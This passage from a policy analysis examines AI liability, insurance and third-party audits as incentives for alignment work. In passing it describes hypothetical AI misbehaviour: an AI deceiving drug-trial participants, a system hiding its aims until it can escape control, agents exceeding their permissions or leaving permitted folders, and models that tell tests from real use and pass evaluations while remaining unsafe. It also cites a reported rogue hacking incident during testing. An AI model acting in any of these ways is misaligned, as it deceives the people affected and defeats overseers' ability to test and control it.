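Better records would help, but the developer controls many of them. A company that expects a lawsuit may avoid investigating a suspicious result, since the investigation could later prove that the company knew about a danger. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in liability, because society depends on developers to discover and disclose new risks. National Law Review advises companies to treat their safety documents as future court exhibits. Companies could respond by testing more carefully, or they could just word the documents more cautiously.

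Harm can also be spread too thinly for any one victim to sue. If a chatbot's bad financial advice costs 10 million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but no single claim is worth a lawyer's time. Victims can combine their claims in a class action if the cases are similar enough. A government lawyer can also sue on the public's behalf, as several US states have done.

### Damages for disasters that didn't happen

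Developers have no reason to fear damages for a disaster that kills most people or destroys the legal system, because no court could compensate anyone afterward. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for this risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish especially bad conduct.

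In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part, some of whom fall ill. Their injuries may be fairly cheap to compensate, but the accident shows that the developer was willing to release a system it couldn't control. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

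The size of the award depends on how often such warnings occur. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the chance of a revealing smaller accident is 2% a year, punitive damages of $5 billion would bring the developer's expected payment to $100 million a year. A developer with $2 billion couldn't pay such an award. Partly for this reason, Weil's plan also includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes.

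American law doesn't currently allow this. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, a court could probably add no more than about $90 million, less than 2% of the required $5 billion. Weil calls for strict liability as well as more flexible punitive damages in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal.

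One objection is that a company could train its model to avoid the kinds of small accident that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster any less likely. Weil agrees in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this is a real problem, and he proposes tying punitive damages to how closely the two risks are connected. The developer would owe large punitive damages if the best way to prevent the smaller accident would also have made a disaster less likely, but little or nothing extra if a simple filter would have prevented the accident without affecting the larger risk.

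That solution requires a court to estimate how much a precaution would have reduced the probability of something that has never happened. Experts disagree about such probabilities by factors of a thousand or more, and each side would hire experts whose estimates favored it. In the example above, changing the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would cut the award from $5 billion to $50 million. Large awards might also tempt people to let an AI system harm them slightly so that they could sue.

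Weil concedes that his plan does little about disasters that come without warning. This is a large exception, because a system that hides its aims until it can succeed would cause few small accidents beforehand. The plan is more useful against dangers that appear gradually, such as agents that increasingly exceed their permissions.

Critics who accept the danger also disagree about how much to expect from courts. Ramakrishnan, with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, argues that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate the industry. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers don't bear the risks they create for others. But liability does this only when a victim can sue and the developer can pay, so it is weakest for the disasters that worry Weil most.

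### European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. If a company builds another developer's model into a product and the model makes the product defective, the model's developer can be liable too.

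The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Contracts can't limit or exclude this liability, so the damage caps in developers' business terms don't apply to these claims.

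The directive doesn't cover many harms from AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A company has no claim if an AI agent attacks its servers, and neither does a person who only loses money or suffers discrimination. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence could apply to alignment faults that no existing test can detect.

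The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims for harms outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend on each country's rules.

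### American cases

American courts are deciding how existing law applies to chatbots, mostly in cases about suicide and violence. In February 2026, a California judge ordered many of the cases against OpenAI to proceed together as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Families claim that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, partly because OpenAI designed it to please users. The cases were still pending on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

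Strict product liability generally doesn't cover services, and it is disputed whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let a mother's claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed against Character Technologies, which makes chatbot characters. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets the decision as treating the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case didn't resolve the dispute.

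OpenAI has continued to contest liability. In October, it asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November, it told another court that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

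Causation is also disputed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI responded that his misuse of the chatbot caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In another case, parents suing over their son's fatal overdose cite a California law that prevents AI companies from avoiding liability by arguing that a chatbot caused harm autonomously, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*. The companies can still argue that something else caused the harm.

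In April 2026, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that this procedural ruling concerned whether the case could run alongside a similar one in state court. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

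Eight state governments sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the company's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research. If the states win, developers will have more reason to keep such promises, but they may also make fewer of them.

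California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company's testing a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order safer practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

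Like Weil's proposal, California's lawsuit responds to a danger that a smaller accident revealed. But Bonta doesn't need to estimate the cost of a future catastrophe, because taking away the profits from carelessness can be enough to remove the motive for it. In the running example, a guaranteed loss of $81 million a year would cancel what a developer with a share of 0.2 saves by spending too little. If a court caught only one such developer in ten, it would have to take $810 million from that developer.

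### Bills in Congress

Federal legislation could resolve some of the uncertainty. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous systems. It would also stop developers from using their contracts to waive this liability.

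Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would reduce AI developers' liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their system to serve a client. The client generally couldn't sue the developer over the system's errors. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the system's design specifications. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or dishonestly.

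The RISE Act would give professionals better information in return for bearing more of the risk. This is reasonable for errors a competent doctor can catch, such as an implausible dose, but less so for faults that appear only in rare conditions, because the doctor can't find them and the developer has less reason to look for them.

### Public fines

Fines also give developers a reason to be careful, and a regulator can impose them before anyone is hurt. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a much lower maximum for developers that break its reporting rules or their own published safety policies. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident relies on an older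 consumer law. It seeks $2,500 for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

The table compares the maximum fines with Anthropic's recent revenue, which is about $67 billion at a yearly rate.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly turnover, or about $2 billion at this rate | 11 days |
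| California's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About a second |

The European cap is lower in practice for a fast-growing company because it is based on the previous year's revenue. If revenue triples, the maximum is 1% of current revenue. The small Californian amounts can add up, depending on what a court counts as a violation. The 80 incidents that Bonta mentions in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* would come to $200,000, while a million deceived customers would come to $2.5 billion.

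In the running example, a $2 billion fine that was certain to follow an accident would raise the developer's share of the harm from 0.2 to 0.4. The developer would then spend $139 million, and the risk of an accident would fall from 5% to 2.5%. If the fine had only a one in four chance of being imposed, the share would be 0.25, the developer would spend $92 million, and the risk would be 4%. Neither calculation applies to a developer that has already lost all its assets to victims, because it would have nothing left to pay the fine.

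### Evidence from medicine and manufacturing

Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can improve safety, but also that some of the care it encourages is wasteful. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five US states that limited malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. They found that preventable complications in hospitals became more common after the limits took effect. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied patients on active duty in the US armed forces, who can't sue over treatment in military hospitals. They found that the hospitals' immunity reduced spending on these patients' hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to their health.

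Liability's effect on innovation depends on its size. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers and found that, at the average level of liability costs in their data, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Companies with very high liability costs did less research.

Liability can also create a market for safer tools. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical-device patenting fell by about 14% after states limited the damages patients could win from doctors and hospitals. Providers that expect to pay less for accidents have less reason to buy equipment that prevents them. For AI, this suggests that making downstream firms liable could increase what they pay developers for safer models.

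Suppliers may leave a market if they can't predict or control their liability. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the material but hadn't made the implants. DuPont won almost all the cases at great expense. It and other large suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. Galasso and Luo estimate in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patenting of implants fell by about 36% compared with other medical devices. The suppliers' own innovation didn't clearly change. A developer of general-purpose models is in a similar position when it sells to a small medical company, because the damages may be far larger than the fees.

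Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can suppress products whose benefits go largely to people other than the buyer, and cites as evidence the recovery of the US vaccine market after Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1986. Lawsuits over one childhood vaccine had risen from nine in 1978–81 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to a 2011 US Supreme Court decision. Two of the vaccine's three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded by creating a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate injured people, and by shielding manufacturers from most lawsuits.

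Customers, as well as developers, can prevent accidents. A 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents became less likely when an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Full compensation from an AI developer could similarly make a customer less careful about what it lets an agent do. Courts can limit this effect by reducing the award when the victim was also at fault.

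### Openly released models

Over-deterrence is a particular concern for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer often earns nothing from each user, can't monitor what people do and can't withdraw a copy after discovering a fault. Suppose releasing a model openly would earn its developer $10 million, bring others $300 million in benefits and do $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $40 million, so it would keep the model closed even though the release would bring society a net gain of $260 million.

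Ramakrishnan argues that the outside benefits may be large because independent researchers can study an open model's internal workings and open models can keep a few companies from controlling the market. A model that finds security flaws may also help defenders more than attackers, especially if attackers already have something similar. He therefore prefers negligence, under which a court can weigh these benefits before deciding whether a release was careless.

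A narrower option is to apply strict liability only to unusually dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. American law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would extend this rule to AI developers, because courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous items for others to use. Common activities usually don't qualify either, so the argument for strict liability would weaken as more developers released models with the same capability. Legislators could write a special rule for AI, but they would have to distinguish the ability to attack a power grid from the ability to find faults in ordinary software.

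The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds this software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in it. The exemption protects volunteers and many university researchers, while the company's liability gives it a reason to test an open-source model before selling a product that uses it. If a criminal downloads the model directly and causes harm, victims may go uncompensated, because the criminal may have no money and the volunteer who released the model probably couldn't pay for large-scale harm even without the exemption.

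## Insurance

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it could pay, and only if it takes seriously an accident that may never happen. Insurance turns that uncertain future cost into a yearly premium. If insurers charge careful developers less, developers have a reason to do alignment work now. Otherwise, insurance can make developers less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard.

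### How premiums change care

An insurer usually works in this order:

1. It inspects the applicant, using questionnaires, tests or site visits.
2. It excludes losses it can't price and limits the total it will pay.
3. It sets a premium to cover expected payouts, costs and profit. It may add conditions, such as keeping a log of what an agent does.
4. After an accident, it checks that the customer met the conditions and pays the claim. It can charge more, or refuse cover, the following year.

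Suppose that in the running example a court would make the developer pay $5 billion of the $10 billion of harm. The developer buys $5 billion of cover from an insurer that can see how much alignment work it does. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the premium in millions of dollars is

5,000 · 0.10 · e^(−x/100) = 500·e^(−x/100)

The developer minimizes the total of its spending and its premium, so it behaves as if it bore half the harm. It spends $161 million, which cuts the accident probability to 2% and the premium from $500 million to $100 million.

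If the insurer can't observe a developer's alignment work, it charges the same premium however much the developer does. The developer then gains nothing by spending on alignment, so it stops, and an insurer that expects this charges $500 million. Insurers often limit this problem by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible. The table shows alignment spending and accident probability for two developers that would each owe $5 billion after an accident.

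| Insurance | Developer that could pay | Developer with no assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | $161 million, 2% | $0, 10% |
| Full cover, premium falls by all that effort saves | $161 million, 2% | $161 million, 2% |
| Full cover, premium falls by half that effort saves | $92 million, 4% | $92 million, 4% |
| Flat premium, $2 billion deductible | $69 million, 5% | $0, 10% |
| Flat premium, no deductible | $0, 10% | $0, 10% |

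None of these policies makes the first developer more careful than it was without insurance, and most make it less careful. Insurance can improve the second developer's conduct, but that developer has nothing to protect and wouldn't choose to buy it.

### When insurers reduce harm

Trout (2025) generalises this point in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Insurance can reduce harm overall only where companies are already too careless, and only if insurers reduce that carelessness more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, but says the company didn't fund the research.

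AI developers can underinvest in safety because they lack assets, are racing for market share, do safety research that mostly helps rivals, share a reputation with the whole industry, or have overconfident founders. Trout expects insurers to add the least value where customers are the victims, because customers already punish bad products. Insurers could add the most value for rare disasters that harm outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and committing serious cybercrimes.

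How much of this potential insurers achieve depends on several conditions:

- **Large customers.** Inspecting one company with $1 billion of cover costs less than inspecting a thousand with $1 million each. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
- **Clear liability, preferably strict.** If a customer can escape a claim by arguing that it was careful, the insurer may find lawyers a better investment than safety.
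- **Prompt claims.** Asbestos lawsuits arrived decades after the exposure, too late for premiums to influence the companies responsible.
- **A specialised insurer.** Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, because they keep the savings from fewer accidents and can put pressure on each other.
- **Few competing insurers.** An insurer that pays for safety research may lose the improved customers to a cheaper rival.

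The last condition can backfire under a negligence rule. If courts judge a company's care by industry practice, a monopoly insurer that raised the standard could expose its less careful customers to more claims. The insurer would have a reason to bring the worst companies up to the existing standard, but not to raise the standard itself.

### The record in other industries

Some of the best evidence concerns leaking underground fuel tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened when Michigan closed a public fund that had paid to clean up leaks. Tank owners had to turn to private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent. The change resembles moving from the bottom row of the table to the second row.

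Compulsory insurance can also drive companies out of the market if they can't pay for the damage they do. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond, a guarantee that works much like insurance. About 6% of producers left the market, most of them small firms with poor environmental records, and pollution fell.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve US workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable for workers' injuries. Machinery and labour law also changed in those years, so the insurers' contribution is uncertain.

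Insurers have sometimes reduced liability without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, their lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the attacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose in court, but also less likely to fix the fault. Trout also cites research in which insurers taught employers more about avoiding discrimination lawsuits than about avoiding discrimination.

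### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a new technology that could cause a disaster. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to carry as much private insurance as they could get, which was $60 million at the time. The government promised another $500 million per accident, and the act capped total liability at $560 million.

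In 1975, Congress added an industry pool, which gradually replaced the government's promise to pay. If the damages from an accident exceed the first layer of insurance, every reactor operator has to contribute to the pool. By 2024, the first layer was $500 million per site and the pool could collect about $166 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

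An insurance pool that splits accident costs among AI developers weakens each member's own incentive to invest in alignment. If four developers shared the cost of every accident equally, a developer liable for all $10 billion of harm would pay only a quarter of it, and would spend $92 million on alignment work instead of $230 million. It would also pay a quarter of the cost of its rivals' accidents, which would give it a reason to inspect those rivals.

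An insurance pool created in 1975 gave nuclear operators a reason to monitor one another's safety, but they acted on it only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They then founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer to cover damage to the plants themselves. The mutual accepts only members of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout thinks it matters that the mutual charges in advance, whereas the 1975 pool collects money only after an accident.

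American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells the first layer of coverage, insured Three Mile Island at the time of the accident. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its prices reflected the risk fairly accurately. A 1981 study calculated that premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

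Serious incidents at American plants have since become more than ten times rarer. Insurers aren't solely responsible for the decline, because a federal regulator can also close a plant. The industry's inspectors have relied on that threat, and once leaked damaging information to the regulator to get a company's leaders dismissed.

### What insurers offered in late 2026

AI insurers have much less evidence to work with. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) compared AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' policy filings. False or misleading output dominated the incidents, and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits. Insurers are therefore gaining experience with chatbots that invent facts and models that copy books, but hardly any with models that deliberately exceed their instructions.

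Most existing cover is "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither includes nor excludes losses from AI. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An insurer that hasn't thought about a risk can't charge for it, so silent cover has the same effect as a flat premium.

Insurers are preparing to exclude generative AI risks from general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions introduced in January 2026 by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. Another removes cover only for defamation and similar claims, and the third applies to injury and damage under cover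 for products and finished work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the standard definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI.

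These are counts of permissions to use the exclusions, and nobody yet knows how many policies contain them. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, and AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG had no immediate plan to use its own forms. Customers may also resist. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that if they excluded AI, it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

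Exclusions, like liability, could make downstream firms willing to pay more for safer models. But if an uninsured firm can't pay for its chatbot's mistakes, the people harmed go uncompensated.

Specialist insurers sell cover for AI and attach conditions to it:

| Provider | What it covers | What it checks or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models, up to $50 million | Has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool it insures |
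| Beazley | Business risks that involve AI | Answers to set questions about how the customer governs AI |
| QBE | Fines under the EU AI Act | Proof of compliance with the act's governance rules |
| Harbor, a start-up | Risk left after its own monitoring (planned) | Monitoring of every agent, with power to block its actions |

Some other policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, or exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, this exclusion could apply to every frontier model. The Harbor plan, described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), is closest to observed-effort pricing, because the insurer would see what each agent does.

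Coverage limits are very small for a frontier developer. Munich Re's $50 million is half a percent of the harm in the running example. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although accounts of the amount differed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, partly from its own funds, to settle a copyright case with authors. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

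Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by the National Law Review, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers and brokers agree.

### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million would cover every claim in about 998 years out of 1,000.

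Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that would hit them all at once. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion and must keep that much available. If investors want 8% a year for tying up their money, this costs $800 million a year, compared with $16 million when losses are independent. Premiums could then be many times higher than expected losses, even if the insurer knew the probability exactly.

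Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He worries about a failure in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* gives AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. AIUC sells insurance against such risks, so the figure deserves some caution.

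Shared models also misdirect the price signal, because the downstream firms pay the higher premiums but only the developer can fix the fault. An insurer that has paid a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, but usually only with the rights its customer had. If the customer accepted a cap on damages in the developer's contract, the cap probably binds the insurer too.

### A mandate for frontier developers

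Developers are unlikely to buy enough catastrophe cover voluntarily. Those that couldn't pay the damages have little reason to insure against them, and overconfident founders see little danger. Rich developers can insure themselves by setting money aside, which EconoFact reports some AI companies have considered, or by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Neither arrangement puts an outsider's money at risk.

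Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance, and contrasts a version likely to achieve little with a better one.

| | Weak mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and downstream firms | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | A wide range, many of them small | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
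| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including a captive | Financially strong insurers, but no pure captives |

Under the weak version, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. A single claim could cost $2 billion, which makes that approach too expensive, so the preferred version would force an insurer to study the danger before any claims are made.

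Finding that insurer is difficult. Trout expects, based on conversations in the industry, that a few companies would sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers don't. US law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, although a mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a competitor.

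If the premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's recent revenue. If the premium also reflected a developer's effort, the mandate would raise the share of harm covered in the running example from 0 to 0.2 for a developer with no assets, and raise its spending from nothing to $69 million. But the mandate would add almost nothing to what Anthropic could pay, since it already holds far more than $2 billion. For the richest developers, the proposal depends on the insurer judging the danger better than they do and paying for research that none of them would fund alone.

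A mutual might struggle to do this. Its few members would own it, employ most of the experts and benefit from low premiums. Trout's safeguards are a high financial rating and a board that no single member controls, but neither prevents all the members from being too optimistic together. Governments might also rely on the mutual and neglect their own expertise. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes a different scope, with compulsory cover for certain AI applications and strict liability for some of the harms.

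### Government backstops

Even a mutual could cover losses only up to a limit, so some insurers and policy researchers want the government to cover losses above it. The United States already does this for terrorism. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers about $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. This held up construction projects because lenders required the cover. Under a programme that Congress created in 2002, insurers first pay losses equal to 20% of their previous year's premiums for the relevant policies. The government pays 80% of anything above that, and total payments are capped at $100 billion a year.

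CSIS recommends preparing a federal insurance scheme for AI, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, with several layers of cover, and introducing it in stages. The scheme's main aim is to help businesses adopt AI, which they may avoid if they can't insure it. Leung and colleagues argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that the choice between such schemes should depend on which obstacle to insurance each one removes, not only on precedent.

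Free government cover creates moral hazard. If the government paid for all harm above $2 billion in the running example, a developer that would otherwise pay for all of it would cut its alignment spending from $230 million to $69 million, and the accident probability would rise from 1% to 5%. The government could avoid this by charging each developer a premium based on its risk, but it would then face the same pricing problem that drove private insurers away. Declining to provide this cover by law doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers may still expect a rescue if the economy depends on them.

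### Whether insurers can assess alignment

Insurers can probably price routine errors. They can run a customer-service agent through 10,000 simulated conversations, count the mistakes and multiply by the cost of a typical mistake. Trout points out that AI systems are much cheaper to stress-test than nuclear plants.

To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one task in a million, an insurer would need about three million independent tests without a failure. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, passing them could lower the developer's premium without the model being any safer.

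Cyber insurance suggests what a partial success might look like. It is profitable, so insurers' prices are about right on average, but they have found it much harder to tell a careful company from a careless one. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect the same problem with AI and doubt that premiums will encourage developers to reduce risk. Trout replies that even crude premiums based on a company's size and industry would discourage it from deploying too much too soon. That may be true, but in the running example such a premium wouldn't change with x, so it would give the developer no reason to do more alignment work.

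Insurers can change a company's behaviour by setting conditions for coverage, even where pricing doesn't. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication (more than one proof of identity at login), which is easy to check and prevents many attacks. Trout imagines AI insurers similarly refusing to cover a company that lacks certain defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). There is still no well-documented case of a premium or condition changing how a frontier developer trains or tests its models.

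The first changes may come from smaller companies that sell AI agents, because they need to reassure business customers and can't self-insure. Executives at large developers could also face some pressure from the policies that cover them against personal lawsuits. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might refuse to pay under such a policy if the company had reported a safety problem internally under the September accord. Executives who feared losing that coverage might fix problems sooner, or might prefer that they go unreported.

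## Third-party audits

Customers, government buyers, courts and insurers could reward alignment work more if they knew how much a developer had done and whether it had worked. Few of them have the expertise or access to find out. In a third-party audit, an independent body assesses a developer's systems or safety practices against stated criteria, so one group of experts can do the checking for all of them.

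An imperfect audit can still be worth paying for. In the earlier example, removing a fault cost a developer $600,000 per customer. Each customer valued the fix at $1 million but offered only $500,000, because half of the developers' claims to have made it were false. If an auditor passes every honest claim and catches 80% of the false ones, 50 of every 60 developers that pass are honest, so the customer will pay up to $833,000. Catching a third of the false claims would raise the offer to $600,000, just enough to cover the cost of the fix.

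### Three questions about safety

An auditor can ask how a model behaves, whether the company followed its own safety policy, or whether that policy is good enough. A good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

The developer of a coding agent might promise to test, before release, whether the agent tries to leave its permitted folder. A tester gives the agent 1,000 tasks and counts the attempts. A compliance auditor reads the release records to see whether the company ran the promised test and acted on the result. Neither has to decide whether 1,000 tasks were enough, or whether the company should release an agent that left its folder twice. A developer can comply fully with a weak policy, so those judgements require a standard from outside the company.

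In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to answer all three questions. They define an audit as rigorous work in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They write that, by this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, worked under confidential contracts and tested models rather than companies.

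The paper is the fullest proposal so far, but some of its 48 authors would gain from a larger market for audits. Several work for organisations that test AI systems, and two work for AIUC, which insures AI agents.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Alignment faults mostly fall under unintended behaviour. They checked their list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did little harm or didn't involve frontier systems.

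They also argue that an auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the company that built it. This can happen in four ways:

- **The auditor sees the wrong system.** A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal research agent with far more permissions.
- **The system changes.** Giving the same model a web browser, or loosening one of its filters, can make last month's result obsolete.
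- **Safe parts make an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still carry it out in pieces as part of an agent that makes hundreds of separate calls.
- **Security is uneven.** Good protection around the public product is little help if a thief can copy the model from a research server.

The break-ins of 2026 support this broader view. They happened during tests and training, so an auditor who examined only released models would have missed them.

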